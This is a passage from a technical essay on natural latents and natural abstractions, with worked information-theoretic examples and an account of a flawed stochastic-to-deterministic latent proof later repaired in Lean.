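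The definitions also agree when a boundary blocks part of the information. Suppose two cylinders of gas push against opposite sides of a movable piston that doesn't conduct heat. The piston settles where the pressures are equal, but the temperatures may differ. Two chunks of gas in the same cylinder share both temperature and pressure. Chunks on opposite sides share only the pressure, if nothing else links the two temperatures. Likewise, as information spreads outward from one chunk, information about its temperature stops at the piston.

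Even here the agreement is approximate, because one chunk doesn't determine the temperature exactly. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* explains why more data doesn't remove this problem. A second chunk of the same size doubles the data and halves the variance of the estimate, which adds half a bit of information about the temperature however large the chunks are. By this report's rough calculation, that is a small part of the 26 or so bits that two chunks of 10¹⁸ molecules share if the temperature could be anywhere in a 100-kelvin range.

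The flat magnet mentioned earlier is the Ising model, a square grid of tiny magnets that point up or down and tend to align with their neighbours. Below a certain coupling strength, the correlation between two magnets falls exponentially with distance, so distant regions share almost no information and the natural latent between them is a constant. Above that strength, most of the magnets in a large grid point in the same direction, which can be determined from any large block. Given this direction, distant blocks are nearly independent, so the direction is their natural latent.

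The blocks have to be large. In the model's exact solution, the transition is at a coupling of about 0.44. At 0.5, a single magnet points in the consensus direction 95.6% of the time, which leaves 0.26 bits of uncertainty about the consensus. The Telephone Theorem applies to this one magnet, with larger and larger square rings around it as blankets. As the rings grow, they become more reliable records of the consensus, and 0.74 bits of information about the central magnet survive. But the magnet and a distant ring have no exact natural latent, because the magnet sometimes points against the consensus.

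Wentworth and Lorell's third example is a Markov chain in which one component of the state hardly changes over some period while the rest is thoroughly scrambled. They expect the slow component to be an approximate natural latent between the states at the start and end of the period. A machine with a switch and a ten-position dial gives a numerical example. At each step, the switch has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping, and the dial has a 50% chance of jumping to a random position. The latent is the switch's starting position, and the table gives its errors, calculated for this report.

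| Steps between the two states | Information they share | Mediation error | Redundancy error, from the later state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.90 bits | 0.90 bits | 0.00002 bits |
| 100 | 0.9985 | almost 0 | 0.0015 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.013 | almost 0 | 0.987 |

After one step, the dial still holds information that the switch doesn't explain. After a million steps, the state contains very little information about where the switch began. For a long period in between, the switch is very nearly a natural latent and is nearly all that survives from the starting state. But the Telephone Theorem describes the infinite limit, where no information about the switch survives. The definitions therefore select the same variable here only if someone stops the chain during that intermediate period.

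### A bit damaged once

In the next example, worked out here, the definitions select different variables without any decay over time. Somebody flips a fair coin, and a clerk records the result with a 10% chance of error. Later clerks copy that record perfectly, forever.

Every copy has 0.531 bits of information about the coin. The Telephone Theorem's constraint, that each copy equals the next, holds exactly. The recorded bit is also an exact natural latent over the fifth and fiftieth copies, because either copy determines it and it determines both copies.

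Between the coin and the fiftieth copy, no exact natural latent exists. Heads and tails can each occur with either record, so the only thing that both the coin and the copy determine is a constant. The table compares some candidates:

| Latent | Mediation error | Redundancy error, from the coin | Redundancy error, from the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constant | 0.531 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| The coin | 0 | 0 | 0.469 |
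| The recorded bit | 0 | 0.469 | 0 |
| A hidden bit between them | 0 | 0.298 | 0.298 |

The hidden bit comes from Wyner's solution to this problem. It is a fair bit, and the coin and the record are independent copies of it, each with a 5.3% chance of error. Their errors combine to give the observed 10% disagreement. The hidden bit explains the whole relationship between the coin and the record, but it contains 0.873 bits of information about them, more than the 0.531 bits they share.

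Under the 2020 definition, the smallest summary of the coin for predicting the copy is how the coin landed, while the smallest summary of the copy for predicting the coin is the recorded bit. These are different variables, since they disagree one time in ten.

At least for variables with finitely many values, an exact natural latent between X₁ and X₂ exists if and only if the smallest summary of X₁ for predicting X₂ and the smallest summary of X₂ for predicting X₁ determine each other.

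If they do, each chunk determines both summaries, and the chunks are independent given either one. So either summary is a natural latent.

Conversely, suppose a natural latent Λ exists. It is a function of X₁ that contains all of X₁'s information about X₂, so it determines the smallest summary of X₁. That summary gives the probability of every value of X₂ and, because X₂ determines Λ, of every value of Λ. X₁ also determines Λ, so the probabilities for Λ are all 0 or 1, and the summary therefore determines Λ. The same argument works with X₁ and X₂ exchanged, so both summaries are equivalent to Λ. An exact natural latent is thus the 2020 summary with the added requirement that it be the same in both directions.

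The 2023 form of redundancy gives a different answer if we add a third chunk, so that the chunks are the coin, the fifth copy and the fiftieth copy. This form requires only that no single chunk add anything about the latent once the others are known. Any two of these chunks include at least one copy, so the recorded bit satisfies the requirement exactly. The bit fails the 2025 form because the coin alone can't determine it.

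### The string tree, cut in half

In the string tree, where each string is copied twice, the average string length across a whole layer preserves information about the original string forever. Suppose we divide the tree at its first cut into the descendants of the first new string and the descendants of the second. As before, σ is the standard deviation of the error in each cut, and the original length is Gaussian with standard deviation 10σ. The figures below were calculated for this example.

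After n rounds, the average length in one half differs from the original by an error with variance

σ² + σ²/2 + … + σ²/2ⁿ⁻¹ = 2σ²(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)

This approaches 2σ². The correlation between the two averages therefore approaches ρ = 100/102, or about 0.98, and the information the halves share is

−½ log₂(1 − ρ²) ≈ 2.34 bits

They share 2.83 bits after the first cut and never less than 2.34, yet no exact natural latent exists between them at any depth. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* cites Hans Witsenhausen's result that no informative function of one Gaussian variable always equals a function of another unless the two are perfectly correlated. Going deeper doesn't help, because the averages settle on values that typically differ by about 2σ. The Telephone Theorem still applies, since it requires only that the whole layer have a stable average.

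*Approximate natural latents have exact prices* makes it possible to say how badly the natural latent fails. It measures redundancy in the 2023 form. Let r be the correlation that remains between the halves once the latent is known. The mediation error is then −½ log₂(1 − r²), and at least one of the two redundancy errors must be no smaller than

½ log₂[(1 + ρ) / (1 + r)]

Given the original length, the halves are exactly independent, so r = 0. Its redundancy error is 0.49 bits from each half, and no other exact mediator has a smaller error from both. Allowing some mediation error reduces the redundancy errors. The mediation error and both redundancy errors all equal 0.20 bits when r = ρ/(1 + ρ).

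The best compromise therefore explains about 2.14 of the 2.34 shared bits. The halves have a natural latent if we accept errors of a fifth of a bit, but not if we allow only a hundredth. This case differs from the gas in degree. Requiring an exact mediator leads to an error of about half a bit in both cases, but the chunks of gas share far more information.

The 2025 definition is stricter, since neither half can determine the original length to unlimited precision. A coarser latent, such as one that records only whether the first half's average is above the expected length, is easier to determine. The second half leaves 0.20 bits of uncertainty about this latent, but the halves still share about 1.5 bits once it is known.

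Dividing the tree by layers creates the opposite problem: the natural latent would have to contain too much. The tenth layer has 1,024 strings, and the descendants of each one preserve some information about its particular error. The tenth layer therefore shares more than 500 bits with every later layer, but only 3.33 of those bits concern the original string. The Telephone Theorem, started from the original string, selects those 3.33 bits, while a natural latent between the tenth layer and a later one would have to account for all the shared bits.

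When regions share several features, a tolerance for error can bring the two accounts closer together. In *Introduction*, the opening post of a series on Gaussian natural latents, the best latent between two regions with many correlated features includes the features whose correlation is above some threshold and drops the rest. Since correlations usually weaken with distance, the post predicts that a shared concept will lose its components one at a time as observers move apart, instead of gradually blurring. This resembles Wentworth's network experiment, where only a few channels connected distant neighbourhoods. But he applied his cut-off to covariances rather than correlations, so the two methods may keep different channels.

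### Dogs and laws

Natural latents also cover cases where distance has no obvious role. The general properties of dogs, such as their typical anatomy and gene frequencies, cannot be determined from one dog, which might have only three legs. But two random groups of 10,000 dogs will give nearly the same estimates of these properties. Once someone knows the properties, studying one group tells them little more about the other. The general properties are therefore an approximate natural latent between the groups.

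The Telephone Theorem is of little use here. If we draw a network with an arrow from the general properties to each dog, every dog is two links away from every other, so adding more dogs doesn't create a long sequence of blankets. Dogs resemble one another partly because of a long chain of copying through their ancestors, but we can learn about dogs from a large sample without reconstructing that chain.

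Random grouping greatly increases redundancy. In the twentieth layer of the string tree, the averages of two random groups of 1,000 strings typically differ by about 0.2σ, compared with 2σ for the two halves. Each random group includes strings from many branches, so both averages are close to that of the whole layer. Random grouping doesn't guarantee mediation, though, because close relatives in different groups share details that the average doesn't explain. The same is true of puppies from one litter.

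Laws are another example. Police officers, judges and ordinary citizens all know many of the same laws, so someone could learn them from any large enough group of these people. Physical distance is a poor guide to where the same laws apply. A court in Miami applies the same federal statutes as one in Seattle, about 2,700 miles away, but a court in Vancouver, only about 120 miles from Seattle, does not. A reader of *Abstractions as Redundant Information* made the related point that "illegal" and "it is nighttime" are useful ingredients in a model of the world but don't really have coordinates.

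The laws are redundant across large groups of people, but they are probably not a complete natural latent. People who live under the same laws usually also share a language and a history, so the groups are still related once the laws are known. By the two-chunk theorem, any variable that explains the whole relationship between the groups must determine the laws and whatever else the groups share.

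Laws can be called natural even though people can change them, because changing a law requires changing what many people do. An observer can't change a law just by interpreting the same behaviour differently, which is the kind of arbitrariness the theory has to exclude.

### What it takes for the definitions to coincide

Suppose a natural latent exists between the origin M₀ of a chain and a later layer Mₙ. M₀ and Mₙ are independent given any layer in between, so by the two-chunk theorem each of those layers determines the latent. If the latent is only approximate, with a redundancy error of ε, each layer determines it to within 2ε bits. A natural latent between distant ends of a chain is therefore always information that travels the whole distance, as the first view requires.

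The converse needs an extra condition. Suppose that, from some layer on, the layers agree exactly about the origin, and let C be their shared forecast of M₀. Given C, the origin is independent of each of these layers, and each layer determines C. C is therefore a natural latent between the origin and those layers if and only if the origin also determines C. This condition fails for the coin with the faulty record, because knowing the coin's outcome leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty about what the clerk wrote.

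When the system consists of many chunks, the definitions select approximately the same variable under these conditions:

- Each chunk is large enough to reveal the surviving information with little error.
- The chunks are far enough apart for local details to have disappeared, but not so far that the shared quantity has decayed too.
- The same quantity reaches all the chunks and accounts for nearly everything they share.

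A gas at equilibrium and a strongly coupled magnet meet all three conditions if the chunks are suitable. A single magnet violates the first, and the machine with the switch violates the second if we compare its states too early or too late. A device that sends one bit left along a cable and a different bit right violates the third, because neither end of the cable reveals both bits. If the bits are independent, the natural latent between the two ends is a constant.

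These conditions matter for Wentworth's 2022 claim that two intuitive accounts of abstraction had turned out to be basically equivalent. *Abstractions as Redundant Information* states that redundancy "yields the same high-level abstract information as the Telephone Theorem". The claim was about resampling, since Wentworth and Lorell had not yet defined natural latents. Even for resampling, Jenner and colleagues' informal argument shows at most that F, which holds everything resampling conserves, contains every Telephone summary, but F may contain much more.

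In the string tree, for example, resampling any finite number of strings can't change the limiting average of a branch. An infinite tree has infinitely many branches, each with its own limiting average, and resampling one string at a time conserves all of them. The Telephone Theorem, starting from the original string, selects only the limiting average of the whole layer.

Jenner and colleagues make a similar argument about *minimal latents*, a forerunner of natural latents that Wentworth proposed in December 2022. A minimal latent is the smallest variable that makes all the parts of a system independent. If we know every part except one, only that part remains uncertain, so the parts are trivially independent. The known parts must therefore contain all the information in the minimal latent. This holds whichever part we leave out, so the latent should survive resampling, which makes it a function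 of F too. But two functions of F need not be equivalent.

*Overview of John's writing on natural abstractions* says that a rigorous proof would have to show that resampling leaves F unchanged, that everything else resampling leaves unchanged is a function of F, and that Telephone limits and minimal latents are among the things resampling leaves unchanged. Even then, the proof would show only that both kinds of summary are contained in F. "Equivalent" was therefore too strong a word in 2022, and it is too strong for natural latents without the conditions above. Still, Wentworth's main physical examples, the gas and the gear, come close to meeting those conditions when the chunks are large, which helps explain why the accounts looked equivalent.

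The same appendix proposes an experiment on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. Researchers would train one model to find a minimal latent for the images and another to resample them pixel by pixel, then check whether the two methods preserve the same information. The optimistic prediction is that both would keep the digit and something about the handwriting style but discard the details of individual pixels. The experiment would be harder to extend to the Telephone Theorem, because the writer's intention and style, which link the pixels, are not variables in the image. Without them, the pixels don't form a sparse network with a useful sequence of blankets.

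## How the choice of chunks took over the role of distance

The definition of a natural latent doesn't mention distance. Wentworth and Lorell usually picture the chunks as separated in space or time, and although their proofs don't use this separation, their examples depend on it. They expect two chunks of gas to be independent given the temperature only if the chunks are "not too close together". If the chunks touch, molecules near the boundary collide with one another and so share information that the temperature doesn't capture.

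An example added here shows how much spacing can matter. Each of 1,000 sensors in a row measures the same overall level plus a local Gaussian fluctuation. The fluctuations form a Markov chain along the row, with a correlation of 0.9 between neighbours, 0.81 between sensors two places apart, and so on. The overall level is the obvious candidate for a natural latent, and the table gives its mediation error for several pairs of chunks.

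| The two chunks | Mediation error |
|---|---|
| Odd-numbered and even-numbered sensors | about 430 bits |
| First 500 and last 500 | 1.2 |
| Two blocks whose nearest ends are 10 places apart | 0.09 |
| Two blocks whose nearest ends are 50 places apart | 0.00002 |

When one chunk is the odd-numbered sensors and the other is the even-numbered ones, any mediator between them needs hundreds of bits of local detail, because each odd-numbered sensor shares most of its fluctuation with the even-numbered ones beside it. The overall level becomes an almost perfect mediator if the chunks are instead the sensors on either side of a gap of 49 in the middle.

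Distance therefore still matters, but as a rule for choosing the chunks. The fluctuations fade along the row as the Telephone Theorem describes, but whoever applies the definition must first know how fast they fade and leave a wide enough gap between chunks. The advantage is that the definition also covers cases such as two random groups of dogs, where something other than physical distance separates the chunks.

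### Single rolls and groups of rolls

Chunks also have to be large enough. Wentworth and Lorell consider 1,000 rolls of a die with an unknown bias. Any 999 of the rolls give nearly the same estimate of the bias as all 1,000, so the bias satisfies weak redundancy over single rolls. But their error bound grows with the number of chunks, so it is poor when each roll is its own chunk. They recommend treating the first 500 rolls as one chunk and the last 500 as the other. Either half alone gives a reasonable estimate of the bias, so the bias satisfies strong redundancy over the two chunks.

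*Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* uses the same trick, and points out that strong redundancy over two or three chunks is enough to show that two observers' latents match. It also measures how much the two forms of redundancy can differ. In its test, 24 instruments measure one quantity, each with an error half as large as the quantity's spread. Leaving out one measurement loses 0.03 bits of information about the quantity, while keeping only one loses 2.14 bits. By this report's own calculation, keeping 12 would lose 0.49 bits.

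The effect on the bound is easiest to see with a coin. Suppose Λ mediates exactly between n chunks, and εᵢ is the uncertainty about another latent Λ′ for someone who has seen every chunk except the ith. Then

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₙ

The proof adds the chunks one at a time. Because the chunks are independent given Λ, each one provides no more information about Λ′ when it is added than it would if it were added last.

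Let Λ be the bias of Carol's coin from the earlier example, and let Λ′ be the median of 1,000 flips. The figures below are this report's own calculations.

| Division of the flips | Uncertainty with one chunk left out | Bound from adding these up | Uncertainty from one chunk alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 single flips | 0.001 bits | 1 bit | 0.81 bits |
| 100 groups of 10 | 0.004 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
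| 10 groups of 100 | 0.014 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| 2 groups of 500 | 0.041 | 0.082 | 0.041 |

Single flips have the best value in the second column and the worst in the third. The median contains only one bit, so a bound of one bit is useless. More flips would not help, because the uncertainty from each missing flip shrinks only as fast as the number of flips grows. With a million flips, the bound is still one bit for single flips, but it falls to 0.0026 bits for two halves.

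Grouping doesn't improve every bound. If Λ′ is a bias drawn at random given all the flips, as in the 2023 work, the corresponding sum is about 0.72 bits for single flips and 1 bit for two halves. The advantage of grouping is clearest for coarse facts such as the median, the kind the 2025 definition needs.

### A dog and its atoms

Any 500 flips are as good as any other 500, but the atoms of a dog are less interchangeable. One reader objected to Wentworth that an atom in a particular state could equally well belong to a dog, a cat or an elephant. Strong redundancy over atoms therefore excludes "this is a dog", because it requires too much information from a single atom. Weak redundancy is too lenient, because it requires only that the animal be recognisable with one atom missing, and a dog can be recognised even with a leg missing.

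Using larger pieces works in some cases but not all. The reader imagined a tiny machine in which every atom has a function. One arm might be in the same position whether the machine was digging for materials or moving quickly, so no small piece would reveal what the whole machine was doing.

Wentworth agreed that neither form of redundancy suits most everyday abstractions. He had considered a condition between the two, in which most random subsets of, say, 2% of the atoms are enough to recognise the dog. He hoped to prove that the atoms would then have some simple structure given the latent, with an error that shrinks as that percentage shrinks.

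The simplest version of this fails because of codes built from XOR, an operation that gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match. One can hide a bit by recording a coin flip as A and the XOR of A and the hidden bit as B. Either number alone is a fair coin flip, but together they determine the hidden bit. More elaborate codes spread a message over a large set of variables so that any 2% of them determine it. A latent encoded this way passes the 2% test, although any smaller share of the variables gives no information about it.

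Wentworth noted that such a construction needs each variable to hold an exponentially large amount of data, so he suggested that a reasonable limit on the size of the variables might rescue the result. But *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 1* (2025) discusses Shamir's secret sharing, a code that needs less data per variable, and a calculation added in this report suggests that a size limit isn't enough.

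Suppose the hidden message is the constant term of a polynomial of degree 199, the other coefficients are random, and all arithmetic is modulo the prime 10,007. The variables are the polynomial's values at 10,000 different nonzero points. Each variable holds only about 13 bits, and any 200 of them determine the message, while any 199 give no information about it. The message and any 199 of the variables determine the other 9,801, so the variables are far from independent given the message. Any fix has to exclude codes like this one by some means other than limiting the size of the variables.

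Random subsets also treat all atoms alike, which *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models* considers a mistake. An observer who happens to sample a continuous stretch of DNA needs far fewer atoms than one who samples from all over the body, so the right sample size depends on what the sample contains.

Whether chunks are redundant also depends on what the observer already knows. A dog-shaped head identifies a dog if the observer knows the object is an ordinary animal, but not if it could be a statue. The head, the bark and the DNA become redundant with one another only after the observer has ruled out such possibilities.

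### Redundancy over chosen subsets

A reader of *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models* suggested a more flexible definition. List the subsets of atoms that are each enough to identify the dog, and call "dog" redundant over that list. In general, a latent Λ is redundant over a collection of subsets if

H(Λ | A) ≤ ε for every subset A in the collection

Redundancy is strong when the collection contains each chunk as its own subset, and weak when it contains every subset that leaves out just one chunk. The subsets may differ in size and may overlap. A latent is more useful if the collection has many subsets and they are small.

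This definition keeps much of the original guarantee. Suppose m of the subsets have no chunk common to all of them. By an extension of the coin-flip argument made for this report, any exact mediator between the chunks then determines the latent to within mε bits. If two of the subsets don't overlap, as with a dog's head and one of its paws, then m is 2 and the bound is as good as for two ordinary chunks. If some chunk belongs to every subset, the guarantee can fail, because the latent might be a detail found only in that chunk.

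The drawback is that somebody has to find the list. *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models* proposes to search for it. For every subset of the variables, the procedure extracts the information that only the whole subset reveals, such as the hidden bit in the XOR code. It adds the extracted information to the original variables, then looks for information shared within every subset of the enlarged pool. The procedure can handle Shamir's code because every set of 200 variables yields the same message, and the second step merges the copies.

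The post acknowledges that the search is computationally intractable. Five variables have 31 non-empty subsets, so the enlarged pool can have 31 members and about two billion subsets. With six variables, the pool can have about 9 × 10¹⁸ subsets. A practical version would have to rely on guesses about which groupings to try, which reintroduces the choice the search was meant to remove.

Sam Eisenstat's theory of concepts, *condensation*, allows a separate latent for every subset of the observed variables, rather than one latent over a fixed list of chunks. The post *Condensation* describes the theory's goals and methods as similar to those of natural latents. *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* explains how the latents are scored. For any set of observed variables, the score is the total entropy of all the latents that contribute to them, counting only what each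 latent adds to those that cover more variables. The score is perfect if this total equals the entropy of the observed variables.

In the field of tulips and sunflowers, for example, height and colour each have 3.32 bits of entropy. One shared latent holds the 1 bit for species, and each variable has a private latent for its remaining 2.32 bits. The total for height is 1 + 2.32 = 3.32 bits, which is ideal because it equals the entropy of height. The totals for colour and for the pair also equal their entropies. If a single latent held everything instead, the total for height would be 5.64 bits, because it would include details of colour unrelated to height.

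*A summary of Condensation* proves that combining all the latents that contribute to more than one member of a group gives a weak natural latent over that group. If no smaller set within the group shares anything extra, the latent common to the whole group is a strong natural latent. One condensation can therefore supply natural latents for many groupings, without anyone having to choose a grouping in advance.

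Condensation allows a perfect score only if each latent can be read from any single variable it contributes to. If the variables are atoms, "dog" fails this test just as it fails strong redundancy, so someone must first combine the atoms into larger pieces. Two observers don't need to agree on how to group the variables, but, as *Condensation and Relevance* notes, they do have to start from the same "given variables", such as the readings of scientific instruments.

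### Whether locality fixes the chunks

Wentworth defends the choice of chunks by arguing that it is mostly determined by the world. Causes act locally, so the natural starting point is a set of small regions of space and time. An observer inside the world has little choice about this, because its senses and limbs are also in particular places. He conceded that the regions could be coarser or finer, or longer in some directions than in others, but he expected locality to settle most of what matters. He and Lorell also expect many different divisions to give nearly the same latent. For example, any two large, well-separated chunks of a gas yield its temperature, wherever the boundaries lie.

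The sensor example supports this defence, since the only division that fails badly there ignores position. The dog example doesn't fit as well, because a random group of dogs isn't a region of space. Dividing the dogs by region would put close relatives together, and the shared latent might then leave out much of what is typical of one region's dogs.

*Abstractions are not Natural* argues that when observers do converge, it is mainly because they are alike. Its example is a game in which a player can turn the squares of a six-by-six board black or white. Two players see the same board and differ only in their goals. One scores for black squares in the top half and white squares in the bottom half, and the other scores for a white outer rim and a black centre. Under pressure to keep their programs short, the first would learn to divide the board into halves, and the second into rim and centre.

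A variation added here makes this a question about chunks. Someone sees the finished board without knowing which of two equally likely players produced it. Only half of the squares have a colour that depends on the player. Every column contains a square that reveals the player, so the player's identity is an exact natural latent over the six columns. The bottom row is white in both cases, so no natural latent exists over the six rows. Rows and columns are equally local, so locality gives no reason to prefer either.

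Yet the same board also supports the claim that many divisions agree, because the chunks can be chosen freely and most choices give the same natural latent. If a coin toss assigns each square to one of two chunks, the natural latent is the player's identity in all but about one case in 131,000. In the exceptions, all 18 revealing squares land in the same chunk, so the latent is a constant. Merging the bottom two rows is also enough to make the division into rows work.

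Whether real systems behave like this board is an empirical question. In the comments on *Abstractions are not Natural*, a defender of the hypothesis said it would be false if capable agents in the same environment failed to converge because they had different goals or were under different pressures. The defender predicted that each environment has a discrete set of natural abstractions. Weaker agents might use different parts of this set, but agents wouldn't spread over a continuum of alternatives.

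Researchers could test the same prediction on the divisions themselves by dividing one system in many ways, without knowing which latents to expect, and computing the best latent for each division. For three or more chunks, *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* gives a method that doesn't require guessing the latent. The method redraws every chunk once from its distribution given the original values of the others, and uses the redrawn chunks together as the latent. If some latent has a mediation error of ε_med and a strong redundancy error of ε_red, the redrawn chunks have errors of at most 9ε_med + 7ε_red.

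The researchers would then check whether the latents from different divisions determine one another. By the two-chunk theorem, they nearly do whenever an observer can read each latent from the other division's chunks as well as from its own. Wentworth and Lorell's defence would hold up if most divisions gave one of a few latents and the failures had an obvious cause, such as chunks that touch or are too small. It would fail if the latent changed steadily as the boundaries moved. This seems likely to happen with weather, because what Paris and Brussels have in common on a given day differs slightly from what Paris and Frankfurt have in common, with no clear point where one shared pattern ends and the next begins.

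## Existence, size and origin: what the later definition does not guarantee

A natural latent may not exist even once the chunks are chosen. The Telephone Theorem, by contrast, guarantees that forecasts of the origin approach a limit in every infinite chain of Markov blankets that starts with finite information. That limit may carry no information, as with the noisily copied bit. A natural latent must account for everything the chunks share, so a variable that carries no information qualifies only when they share nothing.

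### Three flips of a biased coin

Suppose a coin's bias is unknown and every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Three flips of this coin have no exact natural latent, even under the lenient redundancy condition of 2023. To prove this, assume that Λ is one. By redundancy, no single flip adds anything about Λ once the other two are known:

P(Λ | x₁, x₂, x₃) = P(Λ | x₂, x₃) = P(Λ | x₁, x₃) = P(Λ | x₁, x₂)

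1. Changing one flip while keeping the other two therefore leaves the distribution of Λ the same.
2. All eight sequences are possible, and changing one flip at a time leads from any sequence to any other, as in HHH, THH, TTH, TTT. The distribution of Λ is therefore the same for all eight, so Λ is independent of the flips.
3. By mediation, the flips are independent given Λ. Since Λ contains no information about them, they must also be independent without it.
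4. But they are not independent. After one head, the chance of heads on the next flip is ⅔.

The strict condition of 2025 also fails, because any latent that meets it also meets the lenient one. The same argument applies to two batches of a million flips, or to any dependent chunks whose values can occur in every combination. One commenter on *Natural Latents: The Math* called probabilities of zero "extremely load-bearing" in the exact case. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* describes the structure they make possible, in which the combinations that can occur fall into separate blocks, the chunks are independent within each block, and the natural latent is the block's label.

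An approximate latent always exists, so the size of its errors matters more than its existence. By this report's calculation, a constant has a mediation error of 0.21 bits over the three coin flips and no redundancy error. The coin's bias has no mediation error, but each flip still adds 0.15 bits of information about it once the other two are known. These errors are small only because the three flips share so little information.

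For two chunks, Harwood, in *Alfred Harwood's Shortform*, gives a general limit. A constant fails only mediation, by I(X₁;X₂). A copy of X₁ mediates perfectly and fails only to be readable from X₂, by H(X₁|X₂), and the reverse holds for a copy of X₂. Some latent that meets the strict form of the conditions therefore always has a total error of at most

min[ I(X₁;X₂), H(X₁|X₂), H(X₂|X₁) ]

For the fair coin with a record that is wrong one time in ten, this is 0.469 bits. The limit can be very loose. If two 200-bit strings agree on the first 100 bits and are otherwise random, the shared bits are an exact natural latent, but all three quantities in the formula equal 100 bits.

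### Redrawing every chunk

The two conditions can be used to test a candidate latent, and in most of the examples so far someone had already guessed the candidate. *Natural Latents: The Math* also proposed the method mentioned earlier for finding one. The method redraws each chunk once given the others and uses the redrawn chunks together, called X′, as the latent. The 2023 conjecture was that X′ is an approximate natural latent whenever one exists.

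Suppose three chunks each contain the same password followed by their own random digits. Redrawing the first chunk from the other two brings back the password but produces new digits, and the same happens to the other chunks. The redrawn chunks, X′, therefore carry no information about the originals except the password. With a die, the chunks could be three batches of 500 rolls. Redrawing a batch means drawing a plausible bias given the other 1,000 rolls, then simulating 500 new rolls with that bias.

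In 2024 Wentworth and Lorell proved the conjecture for three or more chunks, provided that some latent approximately satisfies strong redundancy. They first showed that for X′ the redundancy error limits the mediation error, so only redundancy needs checking. This holds because a redrawn chunk relates to the other chunks exactly as the original did. If a good latent Λ exists, it can be nearly determined from any one chunk, so given any one chunk, the others are nearly independent. The redrawn chunks then share almost nothing with the originals except Λ, and one original chunk predicts X′ about as well as all of them together.

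The errors of X′ are at most 9ε_med + 7ε_red for any latent, so a large error in X′ rules out a good latent. In the paper's test with 24 noisy instruments, X′ had a mediation error of about 0.001 bits but a strong redundancy error of 2.13 bits, so no latent for those instruments can have 9ε_med + 7ε_red below 2.13 bits.

The same method quantifies the failure of the three flips. The redrawn flip is heads with probability ¾ if the other two flips are both heads, and ½ if they differ. A calculation added for this report, covering all eight sequences, gives X′ a strong redundancy error of 0.186 bits. So for any latent over the three flips, the mediation error or the strong redundancy error must be at least about 0.01 bits.

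The 2024 proof doesn't cover the case of two chunks, and it leaves open whether the conjecture holds under weak redundancy alone. A quick way to look for candidates in data is to search for three variables, each of which makes the other two independent. Any one of them is a natural latent over the other two under the lenient condition. But a variable found this way, like X′, usually has noise of its own. A single original chunk doesn't determine the new random digits in X′, so X′ fails the 2025 definition even when it meets the lenient condition perfectly.

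### From a noisy latent to a readable one

Wentworth and Lorell call a latent *stochastic* if it only has to meet the lenient condition, and *deterministic* if each chunk must nearly determine it. They conjectured that wherever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one also exists, with errors not much larger. If so, the strict definition covers essentially the same systems as the lenient one.

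One reader gave the example of a room whose temperature affects both whether a mirror is foggy and whether a person has goose pimples. The two signs are independent given the temperature, and once someone has seen one, the other adds little information about the temperature. But neither sign reveals the exact temperature. Under the conjecture, there should be a variable that either sign nearly determines, probably whether the room is at a temperature that fogs the mirror. Another reader noticed that this works only if goose pimples appear at roughly the same temperatures as fog.

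The August 2025 proof began by redrawing the latent, rather than the chunks, from its distribution given one chunk. That chunk then contains everything the observations reveal about the new latent. The proof then improved the latent until no error could be reduced without increasing another, and finally merged latent values that gave the same predictions about a chunk. The whole proof depended on the first step not raising the redundancy errors much. *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* contained a proof that if both redundancy errors are at most ε, redrawing the latent raises neither above 9ε.

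Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found the mistake. They had spent about 20 hours working through the longer proof to try to improve its bounds, according to *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026). The redrawing step shrank all the errors by replacing the latent with one that is usually blank, then approximated the small errors as squared distances. That approximation requires the ratio between the compared probabilities to be close to 1, but blanking shrinks both probabilities by the same factor and leaves their ratio unchanged.

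Here is a small counterexample, added for this report. Each day, a town holds a lottery with probability p, and half of the lotteries have a winner. Let X₁ be whether there is a lottery, X₂ whether anybody wins, and Λ a copy of X₂. Someone who knows X₁ gains an average of p bits about Λ by learning X₂, and this is the only error.

Now redraw Λ from X₁ by flipping a coin on lottery days and writing "no" on all others. Someone who hears that nobody won will be almost certain that the new latent is "no", because most days have no lottery. Learning that there was a lottery changes this to an even chance. For small p, the error from X₂ rises from zero to about

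p × [ ¼ log₂(1/p) + 0.36 ]

This is twice the original error if lotteries happen one day in a hundred, 5.3 times if they happen one day in a million, and 10.3 times if they happen one day in a trillion. The ratio grows without limit as lotteries become rarer. Redrawing from X₂ avoids this problem here, but combining two independent lotteries, with the roles of the chunks reversed in the second, would cause it in both directions. The theorem assumed that every combination has positive probability. Giving the impossible combinations a tiny probability would satisfy that assumption and hardly change these figures.

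Lorell confirmed the counterexamples and strengthened one until its ratio, too, grew without limit. In the comments, the authors put the chance that the flaw was fatal to a large part of their theory at more than 80%. Wentworth and Lorell had used this result in their 2025 paper as part of the justification for the strict definition, and had to add a correction to the post announcing it. The paper's theorems about deterministic latents didn't depend on this result.

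They did establish a weaker statement. Forcing the distribution to satisfy one redundancy condition exactly, and then forcing the result to satisfy the other, gives a final distribution whose divergence from the original is at most the sum of the two original errors. In the lottery, it is about 0.86p, which is below p. The difference is that this divergence averages over the original distribution, where the latent is never "yes" on a day without a winner, so an extremely low probability for that event adds nothing to it.

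In October 2025 Lorell also proved that redrawing the latent gives errors at most five times the sum of the old ones, if errors are measured by the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each of two distributions with their average. But most of the theory uses KL divergence, and the conjecture remained open for that measure.

Gillen and Harwood tried to settle the question numerically. In systems of two yes-or-no variables, the best deterministic latent they found never had more than about 1.82 times the total error of the best stochastic one. A search over variables with three values gave a ratio of about 1.79. They could not find a general proof, and wrote in January that an automated theorem prover might find one within a year or two.

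It took seven months to find a proof. Lorell (2026), in *Redux: (∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, used AI models for about a month to develop one in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. It shows that for any two variables with finitely many values, some deterministic latent has a total error at most 1,771 times that of any stochastic latent. Other people, also working with AI models, reduced the factor to 698 and then to 96, and showed that it can't be lower than 1.948. Another Lean proof covers any number of chunks, with a bound that depends on how many there are.

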